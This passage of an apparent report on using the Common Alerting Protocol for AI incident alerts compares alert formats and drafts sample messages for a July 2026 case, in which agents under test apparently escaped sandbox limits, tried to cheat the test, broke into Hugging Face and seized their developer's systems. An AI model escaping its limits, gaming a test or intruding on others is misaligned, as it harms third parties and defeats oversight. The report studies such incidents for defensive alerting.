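A message for any of the three systems must also contain exactly one three-letter event code from SAME, the older coding system used in American weather radio and broadcasting. It should also have a six-digit SAME location code, such as "000000" for all US territory. Messages for broadcasters or weather radio need a parameter with the originating organization's code.

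Under the profile, receivers ignore `effective` and `onset`, so every alert takes effect as soon as the authority issues it.

Most AI incident alerts could not follow this profile, because every info block has to be fit for immediate public release. An alert that named a stolen account would break that rule. A public warning about a faulty model could comply, and it could use a new event code, because broadcast equipment that follows the profile has to pass on any three-letter code, including those not on the FCC's list.

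MeteoAlarm, the European weather warning service, has a looser profile. According to the *Report of the 2025 CAP Implementation Workshop and Training*, its programme manager, Joseph Siegl, said that version 2.0 standardizes critical parameters and leaves room for national details. Draft documentation from MET Norway, the Norwegian weather service, lists two MeteoAlarm parameters as compulsory: `awareness_level`, which gives the level of danger and its colour, and `awareness_type`, which gives the kind of hazard. CAP has no field for a colour, so the weather services put it in a parameter. An AI incident alert would give a model's version in the same way.

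The looseness is deliberate. In 2018, a task team of weather services agreed on principles for MeteoAlarm's use of CAP, according to a workshop presentation by EUMETNET (2018), the network of European weather services. CAP should preserve the content of each country's warnings, place no undue constraints on how a service warns its citizens, and cause no undue cost. These principles make it easier for dozens of services to join, but receivers have to handle more variation. A small group exchanging AI incident alerts could adopt stricter rules because it would have few senders to persuade.

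Profiles can also build on each other. A joint Nordic profile, MetCoOp, requires some fields that OASIS leaves optional, including the headline, the sender's name and the onset time. MET Norway's *CAP v2 profile* lists these fields and also requires the expiry time. The Finnish Meteorological Institute (FMI) also builds its profile on the Nordic one, and its messages name both in the `code` field. Countries could agree on a short international profile for AI incident alerts and then add national rules.

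A message that follows two profiles can still mean different things to different recipients. A Nordic message must have an onset, but a receiver that follows the American profile ignores the onset time. If that time matters, the sender should repeat it in the description.

### Rules for an AI profile

The following rules are an illustration devised for this report:

- `code` names the profile and its version, and gives a confidentiality mark.
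- `expires`, `headline` and `instruction` are compulsory.
- `eventCode` contains a code from a shared list of AI events, with the version of the list.
- The parameters `modelDeveloper`, `modelVersion` and `affectedService` are compulsory and always have this spelling.
- Every Update and Cancel has `references`, and every Private message has `addresses`.
- An area block is optional.

Each compulsory field delays the first alert, so the profile should let an officer enter "unknown" for the model's version. It should also forbid software from treating "unknown" as matching every version, because a hospital might otherwise switch off systems unrelated to the incident.

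An AI profile's event codes will change more often than its rules because nobody can list all the kinds of AI incident in advance. The profile would therefore benefit from keeping the two in separate documents. Public Safety Canada keeps its rules, location codes and event codes in three separately numbered documents, so a new event code does not require a new edition of the rules. Recipients also need time to adapt their software. Kaltenberger (2022), in *Impact-based warnings and CAP*, noted that companies reusing MeteoAlarm's warnings wanted notice of new parameters and geocodes.

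### What a profile cannot add

A profile can narrow CAP but cannot extend its structure. OASIS requires every message under a profile to satisfy both the ordinary CAP schema and the profile's own rules. A message with the category "AI" would fail against the CAP schema, which accepts only the twelve existing categories. CAP's binary form has the same limit.

Seven other fields have closed lists of values: status, message type, scope, response type, urgency, severity and certainty. A profile could forbid the severity Unknown, but it could not add a value between Severe and Extreme. It also could not drop the urgency, severity and certainty ratings, even for AI events they suit poorly.

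Adding a new element, such as `modelVersion` in an info block, also makes a message invalid, although a parameter with that name is fine. According to OASIS, the schema allows outside elements only from the vocabulary for digital signatures. A sender therefore can't insert a structured record from another XML format. Pasting the record into a parameter as text would pass validation, but a receiver might display pages of code to a duty officer.

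All additions must therefore go into open fields, mainly `code`, `eventCode` and `parameter`. Parameters exist only inside info blocks, which is awkward for replies. For example, a hospital might want to acknowledge an alert and report that it found the suspicious account on three servers. An Ack normally has no info block, so the hospital would have to write the finding in `note`, where software cannot reliably read it.

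Public Safety Canada uses "profile" for extra constraints on a CAP message and "layer" for extra information in it, and a message can have several of each. AI incident alerts would need a profile for the rule that every alert must expire and a layer for the model's name and version.

### Revising CAP at OASIS and ITU

Adding an AI category or a dedicated field for a model requires changing CAP itself. Proposals go to the CAP subcommittee at OASIS, which develops new versions for the main emergency management committee. Once OASIS approves a new version, ITU can adopt it as a recommendation.

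CAP is unlikely to get a category for AI incidents soon, judging by what happened with floods. The subcommittee accepted a proposal for a flood category twelve years ago, in August 2014, and later classed it as a substantive change, meaning one that alters the standard rather than its wording. CAP 1.2 is still the current version, so senders have to put floods, one of the world's most common disasters, under weather.

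Even a minor release of CAP is slow. OASIS took more than two years to go from its call for comments to version 1.2, and ITU took almost four more years to approve its equivalent. By comparison, the IPAWS profile took less than nine months to go from its first draft in January 2009 to approval as a committee specification, which ranks below a full OASIS standard.

A new category would not help until receivers had updated their software. A program that supports only CAP 1.2 would reject a message with the new category, so agencies would have to send both versions for years.

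Some of the changes proposed for CAP 2.0 would still be worth supporting. OASIS lists a field for naming the profile, which would be clearer than text in `code`, and a way to add structured data through XML extensions. According to the issue list, such extensions would make future schema changes non-substantive, so AI agencies could add a group of fields for a model without asking for another version of CAP. However, these items were still open in May 2015, and an alerting authority that needs a format now should not wait for them.

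### CAP compared with six other formats

STIX and CSAF are OASIS standards like CAP, but for cybersecurity. IODEF is an internet standard that incident response teams use to describe attacks to each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has IRIX for radiological emergencies. For AI incidents, the choices are the OECD's common reporting framework and Agarwal and Nene's (2025) proposal in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, but neither was designed for urgent messages.

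The cybersecurity formats often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that tell recipients how widely they may share information. The labels range from red, for named recipients only, to clear, which puts no limits on sharing.

| Format | Purpose | Required content | Main users | Confidentiality marking | Can it identify a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP 1.2 | Alerts for all hazards | Eleven entries for a first alert with one info block | Alerting authorities, broadcasters, phone gateways | Public, Restricted or Private | Only in a parameter or text |
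| STIX 2.1 | Intelligence on cyber threats | Type, identifier and times for most objects, plus entries for each type | Security teams and sharing groups | Traffic light labels, for a whole object or parts of it | Yes, as software with a version |
| CSAF 2.0 | Advisories on vulnerable products | Title, category, publisher and revision history, among others | Software makers, response teams and customers | Traffic light label, optional | Yes, as a product with a version |
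| IODEF 2 | Reports of computer security incidents | Purpose, identifier, time and a contact | Incident response teams | Sharing limits, for a whole report or parts of it | Yes, as software |
| IRIX | Data on radiological emergencies | Reporting organization, time and context, among others | Nuclear and radiation authorities | An entry for the whole report | No dedicated field |
| OECD framework | Comparable reports on AI incidents | Some of its 29 criteria | Governments and incident databases | Depends on who collects the reports | Yes, as an AI system |
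| Agarwal and Nene | Consistent records in AI incident databases | 30 fields, with no shorter compulsory set | Researchers, regulators and companies | Hides four fields about the submitter | Yes, by name, version and developer |

STIX is much better than CAP for specifying what security software should look for. A STIX indicator, which describes a sign of attack, can contain the pattern `[user-account:account_login = 'svc-backup7']`. Any program that supports STIX patterns can search for that account without the sender and receiver privately agreeing on parameter names. STIX also lets a sender express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and so distinguish a 2% suspicion from a 40% one.

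CSAF suits alerts about a faulty product. A developer could list version 4.2 of a model as affected, version 4.1 as unaffected and version 4.3 as repaired, and a pharmacy's software could compare that list with the version installed. CAP cannot target an alert this way. But CSAF is for security advisories, and a model that recommends wrong doses after an update may not have a security flaw.

IODEF comes closest to an alert because a sender can state what action it expects, such as investigating or blocking a host, and by when. However, these actions are technical, and IODEF reports are meant for readers who work in incident response.

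Agarwal and Nene propose recording more detail about the AI system than CAP or the existing AI incident databases do. They compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and found that neither recorded the version of the AI application. Their schema has fields for the application's version, developer, deployer and purpose, for eight kinds of harm, and for the incident's causes. Many of these details can't be known in the first hour. An officer who has just learned of an intrusion can name the targeted hospital but not the root cause or the damage to anyone's reputation.

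The schema's 30 fields also leave out information that recipients of an alert need: how certain the information is, when people should act by, when the alert expires and what to do. Its severity scale measures service disruption, from brief slowdowns to nationwide failures, so a model that gives one hospital lethal advice without interrupting any service would be hard to place on it.

IRIX shows how much a format depends on the institutions behind it. Countries that have joined the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident must report accidents that could affect their neighbours, and an IAEA centre receives notifications around the clock. IRIX gives these messages a common structure. AI incidents have no comparable convention or centre, and setting these up would take more work than choosing a good format.

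### CAP alone

An officer who used only CAP would write one kind of message for security teams, hospitals, governments and the public. Broadcasters, phone gateways and emergency services already have software that can read CAP messages. But the companies most likely to need an AI incident alert, such as cloud providers, mostly have no reason to run a CAP receiver.

The participants would have to build a profile, a code list, a list of authorized senders and a closed channel. Free CAP software would save some of this work.

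The likely failure is that recipients get the alert but can't act on it quickly. Without software for the profile, a security analyst would have to copy `svc-backup7` into a search tool by hand, and a typing error could make an infected server look clean. An attached list of 3,000 network addresses would cause the same problem unless sender and recipient had agreed on its format, in which case they would again be using something like STIX.

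### A specialist format alone

Many security teams could receive a STIX record about an AI incident today through their usual sharing groups. The groups would need to agree on names for AI systems and types of AI event, but would not have to build a new channel.

This design fails when the people who must act are not in those groups. A hospital manager deciding whether to switch off a chat assistant needs a plain instruction, but a STIX record consists of linked data objects. Converting the record into plain language takes time, and two hospitals might interpret it differently.

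The officer would also have to choose the right format for each event, STIX for an intruding agent or CSAF for a flawed product. In the first hour, the officer may not know whether a model's strange behaviour is an attack or a fault.

### A short CAP alert with a linked record

With this design, the CAP alert contains the event, the ratings, the affected group and the instruction, and a link leads to the technical details. CAP provides two fields for such links. The `web` field links to a page or other text for people to read, and the `uri` field in a resource block links to a file such as a STIX record. The resource block must describe the file and give its type, so that software can recognize a STIX record before downloading it.

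An agency should send the alert without waiting for the record. It could alert hospitals to a suspicious account at 14:05, then send an Update with a link to the record at 14:40, when its analysts have finished it. The Update has to repeat the instruction from the first alert. The Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System, a cooperation between the UN, the European Commission and disaster managers, is a partial precedent. According to the 2025 workshop report, the system publishes a CAP alert for every new event, while a related European laboratory works on impact estimates and needs assessments.

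A link in a CAP alert reaches only people who receive the alert, so the agency also has to send the record through the usual cyber channels. Suppose that of the 43 hospitals in the previous section, 30 have an emergency desk that reads CAP, 25 have security software that reads STIX, and 18 have both. A CAP alert with a link to the record would reach only 30 hospitals. Sending both a CAP alert and a STIX record would reach 37, leaving six to telephone.

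The agency would need everything on the list for CAP alone, plus software that creates the alert and the record from one form, and a secure server for the records. Without that software, an officer could enter the account as `svc-backup7` in the alert and `svc-backup1` in the record.

Corrections are the weakest point of using CAP and STIX together, because a CAP Cancel message withdraws the alert but has no effect on a STIX indicator that a hospital has already imported. If the suspicious account turns out to belong to an authorized test, the hospital's software could go on blocking it for weeks. The agency therefore has to mark the indicator as revoked in STIX when it sends the Cancel.

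The link can also fail if a hospital is offline or its staff have no login for the server. If the server blocked visitors from abroad, as Krause found with some CAP feeds, foreign recipients could not read the record. A public alert should never link to a restricted record, because even the address could reveal a company's name.

Recipients check their download against the file's digest, which stops matching as soon as the agency edits the record. Each edition of the record should therefore have its own address, and the agency should send an Update whenever recipients need a newer edition. OASIS specifies SHA-1 for the digest, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest, so the record should also have its own digital signature.

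An agency could avoid the download by putting both messages in one envelope. OASIS has a separate format for such envelopes, EDXL-DE, which its CAP subcommittee repeatedly recommended to people who wanted to add routing or addressing details to CAP. The subcommittee rejected a proposal to put routing details in the alert because changing them in transit would break the digital signature, whereas an envelope leaves the alert unchanged. However, recipients need software that can open the envelope, so services that expect plain CAP would have to receive the alert separately.

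The confidentiality labels also have to match CAP's scope values. A cautious rule would pair Private with the red label, Restricted with amber or green, and Public with clear. The mark in `code` should give the exact label, because a response team cannot tell from Restricted alone whether it may inform its members' suppliers.

### Whether existing cyber channels are enough

There is a good case for using existing security channels and not using CAP at all. The events most likely to need an AI incident alert are intrusions and thefts, which security teams already handle. National response teams have secure contacts, staff on call and rules for sharing. Hospitals have sector groups such as Health-ISAC, which exchanges information about cyber threats. A second channel would need its own keys, exercises and night shifts, and people tend to overlook messages on a system they rarely use. If both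 channels covered the same attack, recipients could get conflicting instructions.

But health and civil protection agencies may not read cyber alerts. If a model starts to recommend wrong doses, pharmacists and doctors have to act, and a security team may see nothing unusual in its logs. If someone is preparing a biological attack with AI help, the police and public health agencies need to know before any network defender does. A failed AI controller at a power plant could require engineers, hospitals and the public to act within the same hour.

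This reply shows that cyber channels are too narrow, but not that CAP should cover what they miss. Drug regulators already send safety notices to pharmacies, and doctors may trust those notices more than a message from an unfamiliar AI agency. CAP has the clearest advantage when several sectors must act at once, because the sender can write one alert with separate instructions for each sector instead of using a different system for each.

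An agency could therefore start by listing who has to act. If only security teams do, a STIX record sent through the usual group is enough. If a cyberattack also requires action from hospitals, engineers or the public, the agency should add a short CAP alert. If a medical model is faulty, the agency should contact the drug regulator first and use CAP for recipients whom the regulator cannot reach.

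People dispute who reads which channel, but this is easy to test. An authority could send a test message to fifty organizations at three in the morning, through the cyber channel one night and through CAP on another, and count how many had a person reply within 15 minutes. If health and civil protection agencies answered the cyber message as quickly as security teams did, a separate CAP channel would add little for them.

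## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack written as CAP messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack is a good trial for CAP because both companies have published dated accounts of it, which make it possible to reconstruct an officer's messages using only what was known on each day.

### From a test to an intrusion

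OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with each other, but they got around both restrictions and began looking for ways to cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two employees of the AI evaluation organization and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

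The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's responders |
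| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a shared software server, rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI and, from 6 July, the software's maker |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent system of unknown origin | The public |
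| 19 July | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI starts to investigate | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs | The public |

Accounts differ on when the companies were first in contact. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Willison (2026) lists this contact under 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The Decoder, citing Reuters and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, reports that the companies did not communicate until about 20 July. Wolf may not have known about a routine customer enquiry,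 or may not have counted it.

Some of this timeline has had little independent checking. METR focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or the later attack on OpenAI's systems, so the account of the missed signals in May and June comes from OpenAI, which had help from outside advisers. The discovery date of 20 July is better supported because Hugging Face was involved in the discovery.

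### Three draft messages

The following three messages are illustrations, and the agency sending them is invented. Each has the status Draft and a `note` field that reads "Constructed illustration, not a real alert". The messages are restricted to national response teams and the security teams they serve. The category is Security, and the event is "Unauthorized access to production servers".

The times of day are also invented. The update assumes that the two companies told the agency about their finding on 20 July, a day before the public heard about it.

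| Field | First alert | Update | Closing message |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sent` | 2026-07-16T18:00:00-00:00 | 2026-07-20T20:00:00-00:00 | 2026-08-26T20:00:00-00:00 |
| `status` | Draft | Draft | Draft |
| `msgType` | Alert | Update | Update |
| `references` | None | First alert | First alert and update |
| `urgency` | Expected | Expected | Past |
| `severity` | Severe | Severe | Minor |
| `certainty` | Observed | Observed | Observed |
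| `responseType` | Execute | Execute for account holders, Assess for online services | AllClear |
| `description` | An autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's servers last weekend and took credentials. Hugging Face has removed it. Its operator is unknown. | OpenAI's agents probably carried out the intrusion during an internal test, which OpenAI has stopped. They also used an account on another service. | The intrusion is over. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI has shut down the model mainly responsible. |
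| `instruction` | Carry out your plan for stolen credentials: replace Hugging Face access tokens and check account activity since 11 July. | Account holders: replace Hugging Face tokens if you have not done so, and check activity since 11 July. Online services: check customer accounts for misuse in July and keep the logs. | End special monitoring for this intrusion. Keep your new tokens. If you run Artifactory, install its maker's security fixes. |
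| `modelDeveloper` | unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| `modelVersion` | unknown | unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model |
| `expires` | 2026-07-21T18:00:00-00:00 | 2026-07-27T20:00:00-00:00 | 2026-08-28T20:00:00-00:00 |

The times end in "-00:00" because OASIS requires this form for UTC and forbids the more common "Z". The update needs two info blocks because account holders and online services get different instructions. The agency would have had to renew the update several times before 26 August, but the table omits those renewals.

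### The first alert, 16 July

Hugging Face's disclosure contains nearly everything the first alert needs. The company reports that an intruder reached several internal systems and took credentials, and that it has removed the intruder and informed law enforcement. As a precaution, it recommends that users replace their access tokens, which let software log in to an account.

The urgency is Expected because a stolen token can be used at any time, but Hugging Face had not reported that any customers' tokens were stolen. An officer who read the word "precaution" literally could choose Future. Immediate is also defensible because nobody knew who the attacker was or whether it would return. Later evidence supports this more cautious choice, since the agents were still active at OpenAI on 16 July even though Hugging Face had removed them from its own systems.

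Severe reflects the loss of credentials and the intruder's reach. Moderate would also be reasonable, since Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models or published software. Its later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), strengthens the case for Moderate, because the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. But an officer could not have known that on 16 July, when Hugging Face was still assessing the effect on customers.

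Observed is the easiest rating to justify, because the victim had confirmed the intrusion. If the event's name had mentioned the AI agent, a cautious officer might have chosen Likely, since Hugging Face was the only source for the agent's involvement.

The instruction to check activity since 11 July would have set the start date slightly too late. Hugging Face had written that the intruder moved through its systems "over a weekend", which suggests Saturday 11 July. OpenAI's later timeline shows that agents had already found 14 users' tokens on 10 July and tested them. An officer who has only an approximate date should ask recipients to check activity from several days before it.

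### The update, 20 July

The companies found the link when they compared evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another online service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

Hugging Face had reported AI involvement four days earlier, so the new information was whose AI it was. If an alert format had required the operator's name, account holders would have waited four more days for advice they could follow at once.

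The update keeps all three ratings from the first alert but adds an instruction for online services to look for misused customer accounts, and it names the company to contact for details. Receiving software that notified staff only when a rating rose would not have notified them of this request, so software should also compare the instruction and response type with those in the previous message.

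An officer could have raised the urgency to Immediate, because the agents had used at least one other service and might have left access open elsewhere. Raising the severity to Extreme would be harder to justify, because the known damage had not grown. OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" the next day, but that describes how new it was.

The certainty remains Observed because the event is still the intrusion. If the event were named "intrusion by OpenAI's agents", Likely would be correct on 20 July. In the table's update, the description includes the word "probably", but the parameter `modelDeveloper` contains only "OpenAI", so a program that reads the parameter would treat a probable link as a fact.

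The event code also became harder to choose. On 16 July, "cybercrime threat" from the OASIS list looked suitable. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Hugging Face's chief executive wrote that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. An alerting agency should not have to settle that argument. "Electronic infrastructure issue" is vaguer but would have been accurate throughout.

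### The closing message, 26 August

The closing message is an Update with AllClear, since the intrusion was real. Its urgency is Past because the emergency is over, although it still recommends some maintenance. On 28 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) had already linked to fixes for Artifactory, the software in which the agents had found flaws. An officer who considered these fixes pressing should have sent a separate alert about them in July, because Artifactory operators might ignore a message marked AllClear.

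The rating Minor describes the remaining threat rather than the damage. By 26 August the agents were known to have run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, so an officer who wanted to record the size of the event could have kept the rating at Severe. Another option is Unknown, which the tsunami centre chose after the Alaskan earthquake of 2013.

Certainty has the same problem. The tsunami centre ended its warning with Unlikely, because it did not expect a dangerous wave. The closing message here uses Observed, because the intrusion had happened. Both messages mean that the danger is over, but a program would read the two ratings as near opposites. A CAP profile should specify how to rate an event in an AllClear.

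The agency could have safely closed the incident only slightly earlier. On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the internal model. According to its technical report, it found and shut down another version from the same model family the next day. Before issuing an AllClear based on a developer's statement, an agency should ask whether the developer has finished looking for copies.

The closing message should leave out motive, because the investigators described it differently and recipients did not need to know it to replace their tokens. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, while METR found that they seemed mainly to want to know how the test was scored.

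### Two names for one model

The identity of the models changed in stages:

| Date | Public description |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Model unknown |
| 21 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model |
| 28 July | The pre-release model is an internal prototype never intended for release |
| 26 August | The internal model was the main driver |

Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of reporting as long as companies date their corrections and do not silently alter earlier claims. CAP suits this well because a recipient who keeps every Update can see what changed and when.

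CAP does not standardize model names. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the internal model "IM1", while METR calls it "HPIM", for "highly-persistent internal model". If one agency entered "IM1" in `modelVersion` and another entered "HPIM", they would appear to be warning about different models. Most software would ignore `modelVersion` anyway, because no recipient has agreed to use it.

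Even a correct model name would not have helped recipients much. They could not block the internal model by name, since only OpenAI had it. Blocking GPT-5.6 Sol could have disrupted ordinary users without stopping the agents, which were running in OpenAI's test environment with reduced safeguards.

The attack also shows that `affectedService`, a required parameter in the AI profile sketched in the previous section, is ambiguous. Its meaning is clear when a faulty model is part of a pharmacy's dosing assistant, but here it could mean Hugging Face, which the agents attacked, or the test environment in which they ran. The profile needs separate parameters for the service that uses a model and the service that a model attacks.

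SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that AI's involvement does not change the measures defenders need, such as limited access rights and short-lived credentials. That is right for most recipients of these messages, but AI did affect the investigation. Hugging Face found that commercial AI models refused to analyse its attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used an open model on its own servers. An alert could have included this tip for any company with thousands of log entries to analyse.

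### Whether an alert would have reduced the harm

The attack on Hugging Face had ended by the time of the first message, so none of the three could have prevented it. An earlier warning would have had to come from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI seems to have had little it could tell Hugging Face before 11 July. On 5 July, its responders knew that agents had taken over a server inside OpenAI, but there is no sign that they expected an attack on Hugging Face. They warned JFrog, which makes the server's software, on 6 July. OpenAI writes that another team had noticed the agents' messages to each other in late May, but that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not understand the significance of those messages. Keeping the test switched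 off would have helped more than an external alert. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify affected parties.

The first alert might have done the most good at OpenAI. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and knew about the disclosure by 17 July. Two days later, OpenAI's agents took control of part of the company's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. If the alert had included that name on 16 July, OpenAI's security team might have recognized it and stopped the agents before 19 July.

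This is conjecture. The published accounts do not show when Hugging Face found the server's name or understood what it was. OpenAI would also have had to check the alert against its own systems promptly, and its handling of earlier signals gives some reason to doubt that it would have. On 19 July, its monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, the secrets were stolen at about 14:43, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37.

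The alert in the table would not have helped OpenAI in this way, because it contains no technical indicators. It adds little to Hugging Face's public statement, and OpenAI responded to that statement by asking about its own data. To prompt a different response, the agency would have had to get the server's name from Hugging Face and send it to companies that could search for it, whether in a CAP parameter, in a linked STIX record, or simply by telephone.

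Hugging Face's account holders could have acted on the first alert by replacing their tokens. This would probably have helped little, because Hugging Face later found no wider effect on customers, though nobody could have known that at the time. The agency could also have sent a Restricted alert before the public disclosure, perhaps by 14 July, but it would have known less then, and Hugging Face was still responding to the attack.

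The update would mainly have helped the other online services. On 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had used four accounts on four services during the attack, two of them only to read information. The cloud company Modal confirmed the same day that the agents had compromised one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). An update on 20 July could have prompted these services to check their accounts eight days before the public statements. OpenAI says it notified service owners directly, but it has not published when it contacted each of them, so some may already have known.

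CAP could also have sped up the work of national response teams. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) summarized Hugging Face's disclosure for readers in Thailand on 21 July, five days after the disclosure and the same day OpenAI named its own models as the cause. A CAP feed could have delivered the original alert within minutes, though staff would still have had to translate it and decide whether to pass it on.

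This attack was an unusually easy case for an alerting agency. The victim detected the intrusion itself and published an account within days. The agents' operator came forward, cooperated and could switch them off. A criminal group would not come forward, cooperate or switch off its agents, and it might read the alert to learn what defenders knew. The attack also injured nobody, so it cannot show how well CAP would work for an AI event that required hospitals or the public to act.

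The three drafts also benefit from hindsight about which facts would matter, which an officer on 16 July did not have. A fairer test would give several duty officers only Hugging Face's disclosure and ask each to write an alert within 15 minutes. If few of them asked Hugging Face for technical indicators, the agency should add that question to its template.
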